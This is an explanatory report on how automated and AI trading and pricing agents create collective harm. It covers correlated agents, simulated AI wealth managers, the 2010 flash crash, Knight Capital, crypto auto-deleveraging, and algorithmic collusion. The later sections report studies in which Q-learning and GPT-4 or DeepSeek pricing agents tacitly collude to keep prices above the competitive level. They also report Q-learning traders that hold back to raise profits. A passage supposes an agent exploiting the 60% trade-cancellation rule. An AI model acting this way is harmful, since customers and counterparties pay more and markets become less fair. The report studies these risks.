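The variance of the average trade (its standard deviation squared) is the sum of all the agents' variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n) and its standard deviation is σ√(ρ + (1−ρ)/n). As n grows, (1−ρ)/n approaches zero and the standard deviation falls toward a floor of σ√ρ.

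With 1,000 independent agents, the average swings by only 0.03σ, because most of the individual swings cancel out. If the correlation between agents is 0.3, the average swings by 0.55σ, about 17 times as much. Increasing the number of agents to a million lowers that figure by less than 0.001σ, while reducing the correlation to 0.1 lowers it to 0.32σ.

No single operator has much reason to reduce the correlation. If one of the 1,000 operators switched to an agent uncorrelated with all the others, the variance of the average would fall by about 0.2%. That operator alone would bear the disadvantages of using a less popular model, which may also be worse.

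Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, derive the same floor. They add that moving a price towards an asset's true value is useful, and harmless even when many agents do it together, so the formula should apply only to the rest of each trade, which includes errors and responses to rumours. In their tests of seven language models, the floor was about half of a single model's variance.

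### Running or staying in a crisis

A correlation describes how agents behave, but in a crisis each agent also has to guess what the others will do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model this as a trader's choice between running, by selling assets or withdrawing money, and staying. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run is larger than the market can withstand.

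Suppose staying in a market costs a trader £4 in financing and brings in £10 if there is no crisis, while leaving costs and earns nothing. Each trader has only a rough estimate of the market's strength. In models of this kind, a trader who is exactly undecided thinks every share of traders leaving, from none to all, is equally likely. If the market can withstand 40% of traders leaving, she puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at 40%, so her expected gain from staying is 0.4 × £10 − £4, which is zero. If the market were any weaker, she would leave, and so would the others. All the traders therefore leave a market that could have survived losing a third of them, and it collapses.

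With AI, better information gives each trader a sharper estimate of the market's strength. The turning point stays at 40%, but behaviour becomes all or nothing, with fewer needless withdrawals in a strong market and a complete run in a weak one. When AI systems rely on the same public information, the same market can end up either calm or in crisis, depending on what each system expects the others to do. A small amount of coordinated misinformation can then start a run.

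The third change is speed. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that an AI agent that decides to run always gets out in time, while a human succeeds only with probability p. The turning point becomes (c/b)[(1−μ)p + μ], where c is the cost of staying, b is what staying earns if there is no crisis, and μ is the share of traders that are AI agents. With the figures above and p at one half, the turning point is 20% if all traders are human, 30% if half are AI agents and 40% if all are. A market that could withstand 35% of its traders leaving would therefore be safe if all of them were human, but in danger if all were AI agents.

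This effect is larger when fixed-rule programs are slower to get out. Where they already get out almost as fast as AI agents would, p is close to 1 and AI adds little. The model treats AI as a rational maximiser with only two choices, and its parameters were not estimated from data. The model can be used to identify which markets are vulnerable to a run, but not to estimate how often a market becomes that weak.

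Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make ordinary days calmer but crises more severe and faster, unfolding in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. Central banks usually decide case by case whether to lend in a crisis, and that decision may take longer than the crisis. The researchers therefore propose emergency lending that starts automatically at a level announced in advance. If agents know that the central bank will step in once prices fall by 10%, strategies that pay off only after a 20% fall are not worth trying, and the run may never begin. The researchers also want regulators to have AI systems that can test a measure before regulators use it, by asking firms' systems how they would react, adding up the answers and asking again.

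Automatic lending would move part of the potential loss from operators to the public. An announced price floor also makes heavy borrowing and trading safer for operators, so a central bank that offered one without charging for it could weaken their reasons to be careful.

### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents that manage private clients' savings. In its simulation, each agent divides its client's money between cash and 20 large American shares, whose underlying returns come from real daily records for 1990 to 2022. Every day the agents check their clients' risk and trade immediately if needed. They revise their views of the shares when clients talk to them, which happens more often after big market moves. The agents' effect on prices grows with the square root of their outstanding orders, so selling four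 times as much lowers the price only twice as far.

Agents manage 5% of the market in the main version and between 1% and 15% in others. Half of them follow a volatility target, a rule that sells shares when prices become more erratic, and 30% halve a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Clients are divided among providers according to chatbot market shares in September 2026, when the largest chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide use. Kohli uses Ross and colleagues' estimate that 48% of the variation in models' views is common to all providers, and assumes that 40% of the variation in each agent's views comes from its client's circumstances.

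With these figures, the correlation between two agents' views is about 0.49. By the monoculture formula, millions of agents together then vary as much as about two independent investors would. Perfect diversity of providers would raise that number only to 3.5. The result depends heavily on the assumption that clients' circumstances explain 40% of the variation. If they explained 90%, the agents would be equivalent to about 12 investors.

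#### What made extreme falls worse

Kohli measures an extreme fall as the five-day drop in the stock index, caused by the agents alone, that only 1% of periods exceed. This drop was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows how much of the market agents will manage. The falls were about 1.5 to 2 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month. The agents hardly changed ordinary volatility, so a supervisor who watched only that would have missed the danger.

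Cascades died out in these versions of the simulation, with agents managing up to 15% of the market, but this result depended on the square-root rule. When Kohli made prices fall in proportion to selling and gave all the agents automatic risk rules, the extreme fall was about 3% when agents managed 5% of the market and more than 10% when they managed 20%.

Whether the agents used one provider or many made little difference to extreme falls. An agent that likes one share sells another to buy it, so shared opinions mostly move money between shares. The whole index falls when the automatic rules make many agents sell everything at once, and those rules respond to market prices whichever model the agent uses. This result challenges the conclusion of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that limiting dependence on any single model is the way to reduce systemic risk.

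Concentration did matter when something went wrong at one provider. Kohli fed false bad news to one provider's agents for five days. The index fell by 1.05% if that provider had 80% of the agents, 0.67% if it had 40% and 0.19% if it had 10%. When the false news reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% however the agents were divided. Diversity therefore protects against a fault in one model but not against an error that all models share.

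Kohli also replayed seven historical downturns with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, on top of a fall of about 40%. In the slower decline of 2008, the market bottomed out slightly higher than it really had, because agents sold early and bought back before the end.

#### What reduced them

| Measure, applied to all agents | Change in the extreme fall |
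|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | about 0% |
| Much more personalised views | +6% |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on agents' total trading when it surges | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three measures together | −63% |

The measures worked only if they made the agents act at different times, rather than just think differently. The best measure depended on the agents' trading rule. Varying the settings reduced extreme falls by 65% when all agents had volatility targets, but slower trading worked better when they all had rules for cutting losses. The combination of three measures reduced extreme falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. In a harsher test, where other traders withdrew sharply under stress, prices collapsed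 without limit in one of three simulated markets, but in none with the combination in place.

The combination had no measurable cost for clients on average, but Kohli applied each measure to every agent at once. A platform that slowed its sales while its rivals kept selling immediately would probably get worse prices for its clients, so platforms may not adopt the combination unless a rule binds their rivals too. The simulation also leaves out traders who might buy when agents sell, or sell ahead of them, and its agents follow programmed rules instead of using language models.

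The limit on total trading is hard to enforce because it requires information about all the agents' trades, and each platform wants to keep its clients' trades private. In Kohli's solution, each platform adds up its own clients' trades and sends the total through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum across all platforms. The system adds random noise so that nobody can work out a single client's trades from the result. When the agents' combined trading passes 20% of normal daily volume, a circuit breaker caps it at 10%.

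With ten million clients, this private version reduced extreme falls by 41%, the same reduction as a version using the true figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the reduction was only 24%, and the noise set off the breaker on many ordinary days. The same kind of total can also help warn of extreme falls. Across 240 simulated markets, an index based on agents' combined trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later extreme falls, while the concentration of providers explained none of it. Both uses depend on platforms taking part. A platform that left its clients out of the total could keep trading freely in a crisis and still benefit from the steadier prices that the other platforms' restraint produced.

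## Crashes in automated markets: what the trading records show

Electronic exchanges record every trade, so investigators can work out after a crash who sold, who stopped buying and who lost money. This section covers three events: the American flash crash of May 2010, the losses at the broker Knight Capital in August 2012, and the forced sales on crypto exchanges in October 2025. The losses fell on different people each time, and in Knight's case mostly on the firm that caused them.

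### The flash crash, step by step

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. MarketWatch published an edited summary of their report in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

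The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The whole order took about 20 minutes. In a similar sale the company had made earlier, partly by hand and with attention to price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

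A rule that ties a program's sales to trading volume can make the program sell faster and faster, because its own sales add to the volume. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands six times within a minute, counting the first sale. That adds six contracts to the volume, so the program sells 0.54 more contracts (9% of six) in the next minute. Those sales raise the volume again, and each original contract leads to about 2.2 sales by the program in total, counting the original sale. If each contract changes hands twelve times, the program's selling keeps accelerating until its order runs out.

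Trading volume was high, but hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts they bought. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and seldom hold much, at first bought about 3,300 more contracts than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

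By then, offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that in the final drop the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. The drop came after several traders together sold 1,100 contracts, about 1.5% of the mutual fund company's order.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, and more buyers appeared during the pause. The price then rose by more than 40 points. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes while the price was rising. The market could absorb even faster selling once buyers had returned, so the size of the order alone doesn't explain the crash.

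### How the fall reached small investors

Some traders bought the cheap E-minis while selling the shares in the index, or funds that held those shares. This trade is normally useful because it keeps prices in the two markets aligned, but on 6 May it spread the fall to the stock market.

Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped automatically after a large price move, and their staff then had to decide whether to resume. According to the regulators' report, the staff considered whether the price data were wrong, how much more risk the firm could take, and whether exchanges might later cancel the day's trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely.

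Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, described how traders' duties had changed in her 2010 speech *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*. In the days of manual trading, the traders with the best access to an exchange, known as specialists, had a duty to keep offering to trade and to avoid making a fall in prices worse. In effect, they supported the market in bad times in return for their privileged position. By 2010 the fastest firms had taken over much of this business with few such duties, and some were not registered as brokers.

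The remaining duties could be nearly useless. Market makers still had to post a price to buy and a price to sell, so some posted prices at which they did not intend to trade, such as a penny or $100,000. When all the serious offers had gone, orders from the public traded at those prices. Even so, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

Brokers also passed more of the burden to the public exchanges. Trading firms normally fill many small investors' orders themselves, but during the worst of the crash they sent most of these orders to the exchanges. The share of trading on private venues fell from 30% to 10%, according to Schapiro's figures.

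Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls below a chosen price. Schapiro estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of these orders from individuals in half an hour. If they sold at an average of 10% below the day's closing price, they would have lost over $200 million. She offered this calculation as an illustration, and no one had measured the actual loss.

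After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Suppose a share was worth $40 at 2:40. An investor who sold it for $15 got it back, but one who sold it for $17 did not, and lost $23. Schapiro told the radio programme Marketplace (2011) that many more investors sold at unreasonably low prices in trades that stood.

Cancelling trades can also harm firms that buy during a crash. If a firm bought a share for $15 and quickly resold it for $30, the exchanges could cancel the purchase but not the sale, and the firm would then owe a share it no longer had. Firms gave this risk as one of their reasons for withdrawing. The prospect of cancellation, which was meant to repay victims, may therefore have reduced the number of buyers during the crash, especially since nobody knew beforehand where the exchanges would set the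 limit for cancelling trades.

A year later, Schapiro called 6 May a "very profitable day" for high-frequency traders, according to *SEC Chairman* (2011), a note from ICI, the American fund industry's trade association. High-frequency traders made up half of the stock market's volume and sold more than they bought.

### The dispute over causes

The regulators emphasised the mutual fund company's program and how other programs reacted to it. Schapiro and many investors were more concerned about high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested whether those traders had behaved unusually, using records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May.

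The researchers looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little. They labeled the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the others, nearly 200, Market Makers. They then measured how each group's holdings changed, second by second, as the price moved. This relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before it for High Frequency Traders, but it changed for Market Makers.

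The fast traders' usual behaviour offers little protection in a crash. Market Makers tend to buy while the price is falling, but High Frequency Traders tend to buy in the same second as the price rises and sell as it falls, which fits the theory that they profit by reacting before slower traders can update their offers. High Frequency Traders also never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. In the minutes before the pause, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought, while all the High Frequency Traders and Market Makers together never held more than 6,000.

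Kirilenko and colleagues connect this with a model by Huang and Wang in which markets can crash without any bad news. In the model, being ready to buy at all times is expensive, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden wave of sales. This is the same shortfall as in the free-riding calculations, since spare buying capacity protects everyone who trades.

Prices and holdings affect each other, so the researchers do not claim to show what caused what. The study is also not fully independent of the official account, because the researchers had worked for the CFTC and the regulators' report drew on an early version of their paper.

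A third explanation came nearly five years after the crash. In April 2015, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal charges against the trader Navinder Singh Sarao, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The charges included spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one plans to cancel. A trader who displays thousands of contracts for sale can make others expect prices to fall and lower their offers, then buy at the lower price and withdraw the false orders. The charges covered orders Sarao placed just before the crash.

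Kirilenko and colleagues could not test how much spoofing mattered, because their data leave out orders that never led to a trade. False orders may have frightened buyers away. But the gap of 30,000 contracts came from real sales, and it was five times what the fast traders and market makers were ever willing to hold, so spoofing could have made the crash worse without being necessary for it.

Even the mutual fund company's role is disputed. The data firm Nanex argued that the company's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on prices. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that about half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

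The cause of the crash affects who should pay for prevention. If one careless seller or manipulator caused it, a fine could make that person bear the cost. But if the main cause was that nobody had a reason to keep spare buying capacity, punishing one trader would leave the market just as fragile.

### Knight Capital, where the operator paid

In November 2010, the SEC required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls against mistaken orders. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, concluded that it already complied. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes what happened next.

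In July 2012, Knight began installing new software on the eight servers that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician missed one server. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had turned that function on. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold what the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how much had been bought or sold, and it never tested the function again.

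When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. Knight's staff could not find the fault and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which turned on the old function there too. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

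Knight's trading hurt some other traders and benefited others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. When Knight pushed up a stock's price, investors who were buying it paid too much and those who were selling it gained. Much of the $460 million that Knight lost probably went to the people on the other side of its trades. In the flash crash, by contrast, small investors lost money by selling at low prices to others, who profited.

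The operator therefore sometimes bears the losses from a failure of its own automated trading. Knight spent too little on prevention even though it bore most of the damage itself, whereas the theory of free riding implies that an operator in that position should spend close to the right amount. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. If such a check cost $500 and the chance of this failure was only one in 100,000 per installation, each check would still have prevented an average loss of $4,600.

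Knight had warnings as well. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake, and it corrected that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Before the market opened on 1 August, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. The SEC acknowledged that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, but they were still a chance to fix the problem. One account that accumulated unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when it exceeded that limit.

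Making operators pay for the harm they cause would have changed little here, because Knight already had more than enough reason to be careful but misjudged its own risk. Its staff had confirmed that the existing controls worked but had not asked how the order system might fail, a question an outside inspector might have raised. As part of the settlement, Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant at its own expense.

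The SEC also fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost. The losses had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). An operator can lose only what it owns, so if the fault had lasted much longer, Knight's lenders and trading partners would probably have borne some of the loss.

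### Forced sales on crypto exchanges

On 10 and 11 October 2025, several crypto exchanges used an existing rule for losses that a trader could not cover. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that describe the event as one of the largest waves of forced sales in the history of crypto derivatives.

Much of the trading was in perpetual futures. These contracts follow the price of a cryptocurrency but, unlike the E-mini, never expire. A trader deposits a small sum, called margin, and gains or loses as if she held a much larger amount. If she deposits $1,000 and buys contracts worth $10,000, a fall of 10% wipes out her deposit. The exchange therefore closes her position automatically before the loss reaches that point. Traders call this liquidation, and it can happen at any hour because crypto exchanges never shut.

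Liquidations can cause further liquidations, as in other fire sales, and when traders borrow more, a smaller fall in price can start them. A trader whose contracts are worth 20 times her deposit loses the whole deposit if the price falls 5%. If the contracts are worth five times her deposit, she loses it after a fall of 20%. The fall can also spread to other coins, because some exchanges let traders use one deposit to support positions in several cryptocurrencies, and a loss on one can then force the exchange to close the others.

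When prices fall fast, the exchange may be unable to sell a trader's contracts in time. Suppose Ana has deposited $1,000 and bought contracts for 100 coins at $100 per coin. Ben has taken the opposite side, so he gains when the price falls. The price drops to $87 before the exchange can find a buyer. Ana has lost $1,300, which is $300 more than she deposited, but Ben is due a profit of $1,300. The exchange first uses its insurance fund to pay the missing $300.

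If the fund is empty, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which means closing winning traders' positions to cover what the losers cannot pay. It closes Ben's position as though the price were $90, so Ben receives $1,000 and loses $300 of his profit. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) calls this a last resort that spreads losses among the winners by a published rule. In October 2025, several major exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, used it to remain solvent (*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, 2026).

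Ben may lose more than $300. If he also owned 100 coins and had taken his side of the contracts to protect himself against a fall, he no longer has that protection. If the price drops from $87 to $80, he loses another $700 on his coins. He may sell the coins to avoid that loss, which would add to the selling.

Unlike the café owner, who was a stranger to the payment network, winning traders chose to trade on an exchange with this rule. Hyperliquid publishes the exact procedure, so they can allow for the risk in advance. But they act as insurers without receiving a separate premium, and a trader who borrowed nothing may have to cover the losses of one who borrowed heavily.

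The rule also affects how much borrowing exchanges will allow. *Autodeleveraging* notes that traders who borrow heavily drive the use of perpetual futures, and an exchange that charges a fee on each trade gains from their business. If their losses exceed the insurance fund, winning traders cover the rest. An exchange that had to pay the rest itself would have more reason to limit borrowing or build a larger fund. Competition may restrain exchanges somewhat, since traders who lose profits this way can move elsewhere, but most rivals offer much the same terms. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* quotes an estimate by Chitra that 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that rank winning traders in a queue to choose whose positions to close.

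| | Flash crash, May 2010 | Knight Capital, August 2012 | Crypto exchanges, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A large automated sale in a nervous market | Old code on one server | A sharp fall in prices |
| Amplifier | Rapid reselling, then the withdrawal of buyers | No automatic stop, and a repair that spread the fault | Forced sales of positions with little margin |
| Who bore the loss | Investors who sold at very low prices | Mostly Knight | Traders with little margin, then insurance funds and winning traders |
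| Who repaid whom | Buyers returned shares after exchanges cancelled 20,000 trades | Knight paid a $12 million fine | Winners' profits covered what losers could not pay |
| Who paid for later safeguards | Exchanges, through new trading halts, and brokers, through new controls | Knight, through an outside consultant | Winning traders were still the last line of defence in early 2026 |

### From fixed rules to agents that reason

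These events are good evidence of how losses spread among trading programs once prices begin to fall, but they are much less useful for predicting how often AI agents will start a crash. The evidence on forced sales applies most directly to AI agents, because an exchange closes a position when the margin runs out, regardless of what kind of program opened it.

Markets with many AI agents would probably also run short of buyers in a crash. The fast traders of 2010 held few contracts because holding more would have put their own money at risk. A cleverer program would not hold more unless its operator was willing to accept larger losses.

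Given the mutual fund company's order, an agent that reasons might notice that the price was collapsing and wait. But caution also made the flash crash worse. After their programs stopped, people at the trading firms considered the situation, found good reasons to stay out, and left the public with almost no one to sell to. Agents that reasoned the same way would reach that decision sooner. If many used the same model and data, they might also reach it at the same moment.

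Reasoning also failed at Knight, where staff worked out a repair under pressure that spread the fault from one server to eight. An agent with permission to change software could make a similar mistake within seconds, though it might also notice much earlier that 212 orders should not produce 4 million trades.

Faults in fixed rules are easier to find beforehand than faults in language-model agents. Knight could have found its problem by running the old function once, because the same instructions would have failed the same way every time. A language-model agent may pass a test and still act differently when the situation or the wording of its instructions changes.

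Agents can also read the market's rules. If exchanges cancel trades only when the price is at least 60% away from normal, an agent told to maximise profit might work out that it can keep a share bought at 59% below normal. A fixed program would exploit that limit only if its programmer had thought of it.

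## Pricing algorithms: collective harm without a crash

Pricing programs can cost outsiders money while prices hardly move, which makes the harm easier to miss than a crash. Suppose two shops' programs settle on a steady price of $1.92 for a product that would sell for $1.47 if the shops competed. Customers then pay 45 cents extra on every purchase for as long as this lasts, even though both programs are working as intended and neither shop has necessarily broken a rule.

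A market can therefore be stable and still work badly. Winston Wei Dou, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators have to protect competition and efficiency as well as stability. The incentives also differ from those behind a crash, where the 100 operators who spent too little on safeguards would all have gained if everyone had spent more. Sellers profit when their programs keep prices high, so a bargain among them would make this harm worse, even though bargains could reduce other kinds of harm.

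### Why a seller might not undercut its rival

The two prices above come from a model used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) and copied in many later experiments. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make, and 100 potential customers each choose one of the products or buy nothing. The competitive price is $1.47. When both sellers charge it, neither can gain in a single round by changing its price alone. When both charge $1.92, their combined profit is as high as a monopolist could make it.

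Under the model's demand formula, each seller earns about $22 a round at the competitive price of $1.47 and $34 at the monopoly price. The higher price costs customers about $39 a round in total, but the sellers together gain only $23 of that. The other $16 is lost because 21 customers who would have bought at the competitive price no longer buy.

A seller earning $34 a round at a price of $1.92 could cut its price to $1.66, take customers from its rival and earn $41 that round. If the rival then dropped to the competitive price for good, the first seller could do no better than match it and earn $22 in every later round. A seller that expects this response has reason not to cut its price. Economists call it tacit collusion when such expected punishments keep prices high without any agreement.

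### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs would discover tacit collusion by themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each action. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so its table had 225 rows (one for each pair) and 15 columns. After each round it updated the entry it had just used:

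new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the weight on new experience and δ is how much future profit counts relative to current profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is $500. If the program earns $34 and the best entry in the next row is $520, the new estimate is about $504. The program, whose only reward is profit, starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to the ones with the highest estimates.

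The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate, yet their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When both settled on the same price, it was often $1.78, a margin of 78 cents over cost instead of the competitive 47 cents.

To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. A rival that had been charging $1.78 cut its own price to about $1.54, and in most cases both were back at the old price within five to seven rounds. The first cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profit. High prices therefore depended on rivals punishing price cuts and were not simply a failure to learn. The effect weakened with more sellers but did not disappear. The programs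 made 85% of the possible extra profit with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The main objection is that the programs take too long to learn. With moderate experimentation, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulations. But when they paired trained programs with new rivals, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the maximum. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so training in advance helps, but the programs still have to learn to coordinate with each new rival.

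The result also depends on the type of program. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other standard learning algorithms in a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but they did not announce when they installed it. The researchers therefore looked for dates when a station's pricing pattern changed abruptly, such as when it began changing prices much more often. Most of these dates fell around the time the software became available.

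Stations that install software may differ from those that don't, for example because their managers already expect higher profits. To allow for this, the researchers predicted which stations would adopt it from decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and her co-authors reported that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with a local competitor. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. The later version, which Harrington (2024) quotes, extends this pattern to places with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

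If the software only helped stations judge what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern fits tacit collusion better, though a new pricing policy could produce the same abrupt change as new software. A headquarters that bought software may also have changed other things at the same time, and these could have mattered more where stations compete.

The price data also can't show how the programs kept margins up. Two rivals' programs might have learned not to undercut each other, or they might have priced alike because one supplier designed both. Harrington notes that many German stations used software from one developer, a2i Systems.

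### Sellers that run on language models

Operators can skip the long training period by using a language model, which needs only a few sentences of instruction. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The researchers did not tell it how demand worked or that its rival was also a program.

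The researchers told the agent to maximise long-run profit in two versions of the instructions. In the first, they also told it not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times, with 300 rounds per run. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first version. The average price with the second was $1.69, still well above $1.47. In February 2026, they repeated the first test with the newer model GPT-5.2, and the average price was $1.79.

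The agents' notes may explain why prices stayed high. Some included warnings against starting a price war, so the researchers rewound completed runs, replaced an agent's notes with one of these warnings and let the agent choose its price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average. Notes in favour of undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

In practice, the agents retaliated only mildly. With the first instruction, an agent responded to a 10-cent cut by lowering its price by about 1 cent in the next round. Under the model's demand formula, a seller charging the monopoly price would gain from undercutting a rival that responded so weakly. The agents were avoiding a price war that their rivals were unlikely to start, so poor judgement may explain more of their high prices than it does of the Q-learning programs' high prices.

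When Fish and colleagues gave competing agents different instructions, the agent reminded about lower prices charged less and earned more. Operators therefore have some reason to choose the more competitive instruction, which helps customers. But if both operators choose it, GPT-4's average price is still $1.69.

#### Later tests

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and only partly reproduced the result. With the first instruction, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but rarely reached the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level.

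In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 agents as sellers and varied the agents' goals, information, size and number. They instructed "patient" agents to care about future profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
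| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three identical patient agents | 36% |
| Four identical patient agents | 11% |
| Five identical patient agents | 3% |

Variety among agents mostly protected customers here, so monoculture can raise prices as well as make agents fail together. Mixing model sizes was an exception, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Prices also rose when the number of sellers went from two to three, although more competitors are usually expected to lower prices.

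Prices also depend on how an operator connects a model to the market. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents kept prices high, even for identical products, when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. Agents moved towards the competitive price when they saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could miss this difference. The second arrangement is also cheaper to run, so sellers of low-value goods might choose it.

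Agents can coordinate in harmful ways without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. All these results come from simulations, although Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Keppo and colleagues think such tools are too new to have produced enough public data for a study like the German one.

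### Traders that learn to hold back

In financial markets, traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two speculators learn that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys the amount that is most profitable for itself given what the other buys, each buys about 3,300 shares. The price rises to $106.67, and each makes about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500 shares, the price stops at $105 and each makes $12,500. The people who sell to them receive $1.67 less per share, and the market price is a less accurate measure of what the share is worth.

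*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji) simulates a market in which Q-learning traders receive information before others do. The traders earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways this happened, depending on how much random trading there was.

With little random trading, traders can tell from the price whether someone has traded too aggressively. The programs learned that pushing the price past a certain point would set off aggressive trading by the others, so they held back. With a lot of random trading, large trades sometimes lost money through bad luck. The programs then stopped making them and rarely learned that they would usually have been profitable. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". In both cases the market became less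 liquid and prices less informative. At moderate levels of random trading, the programs did not collude.

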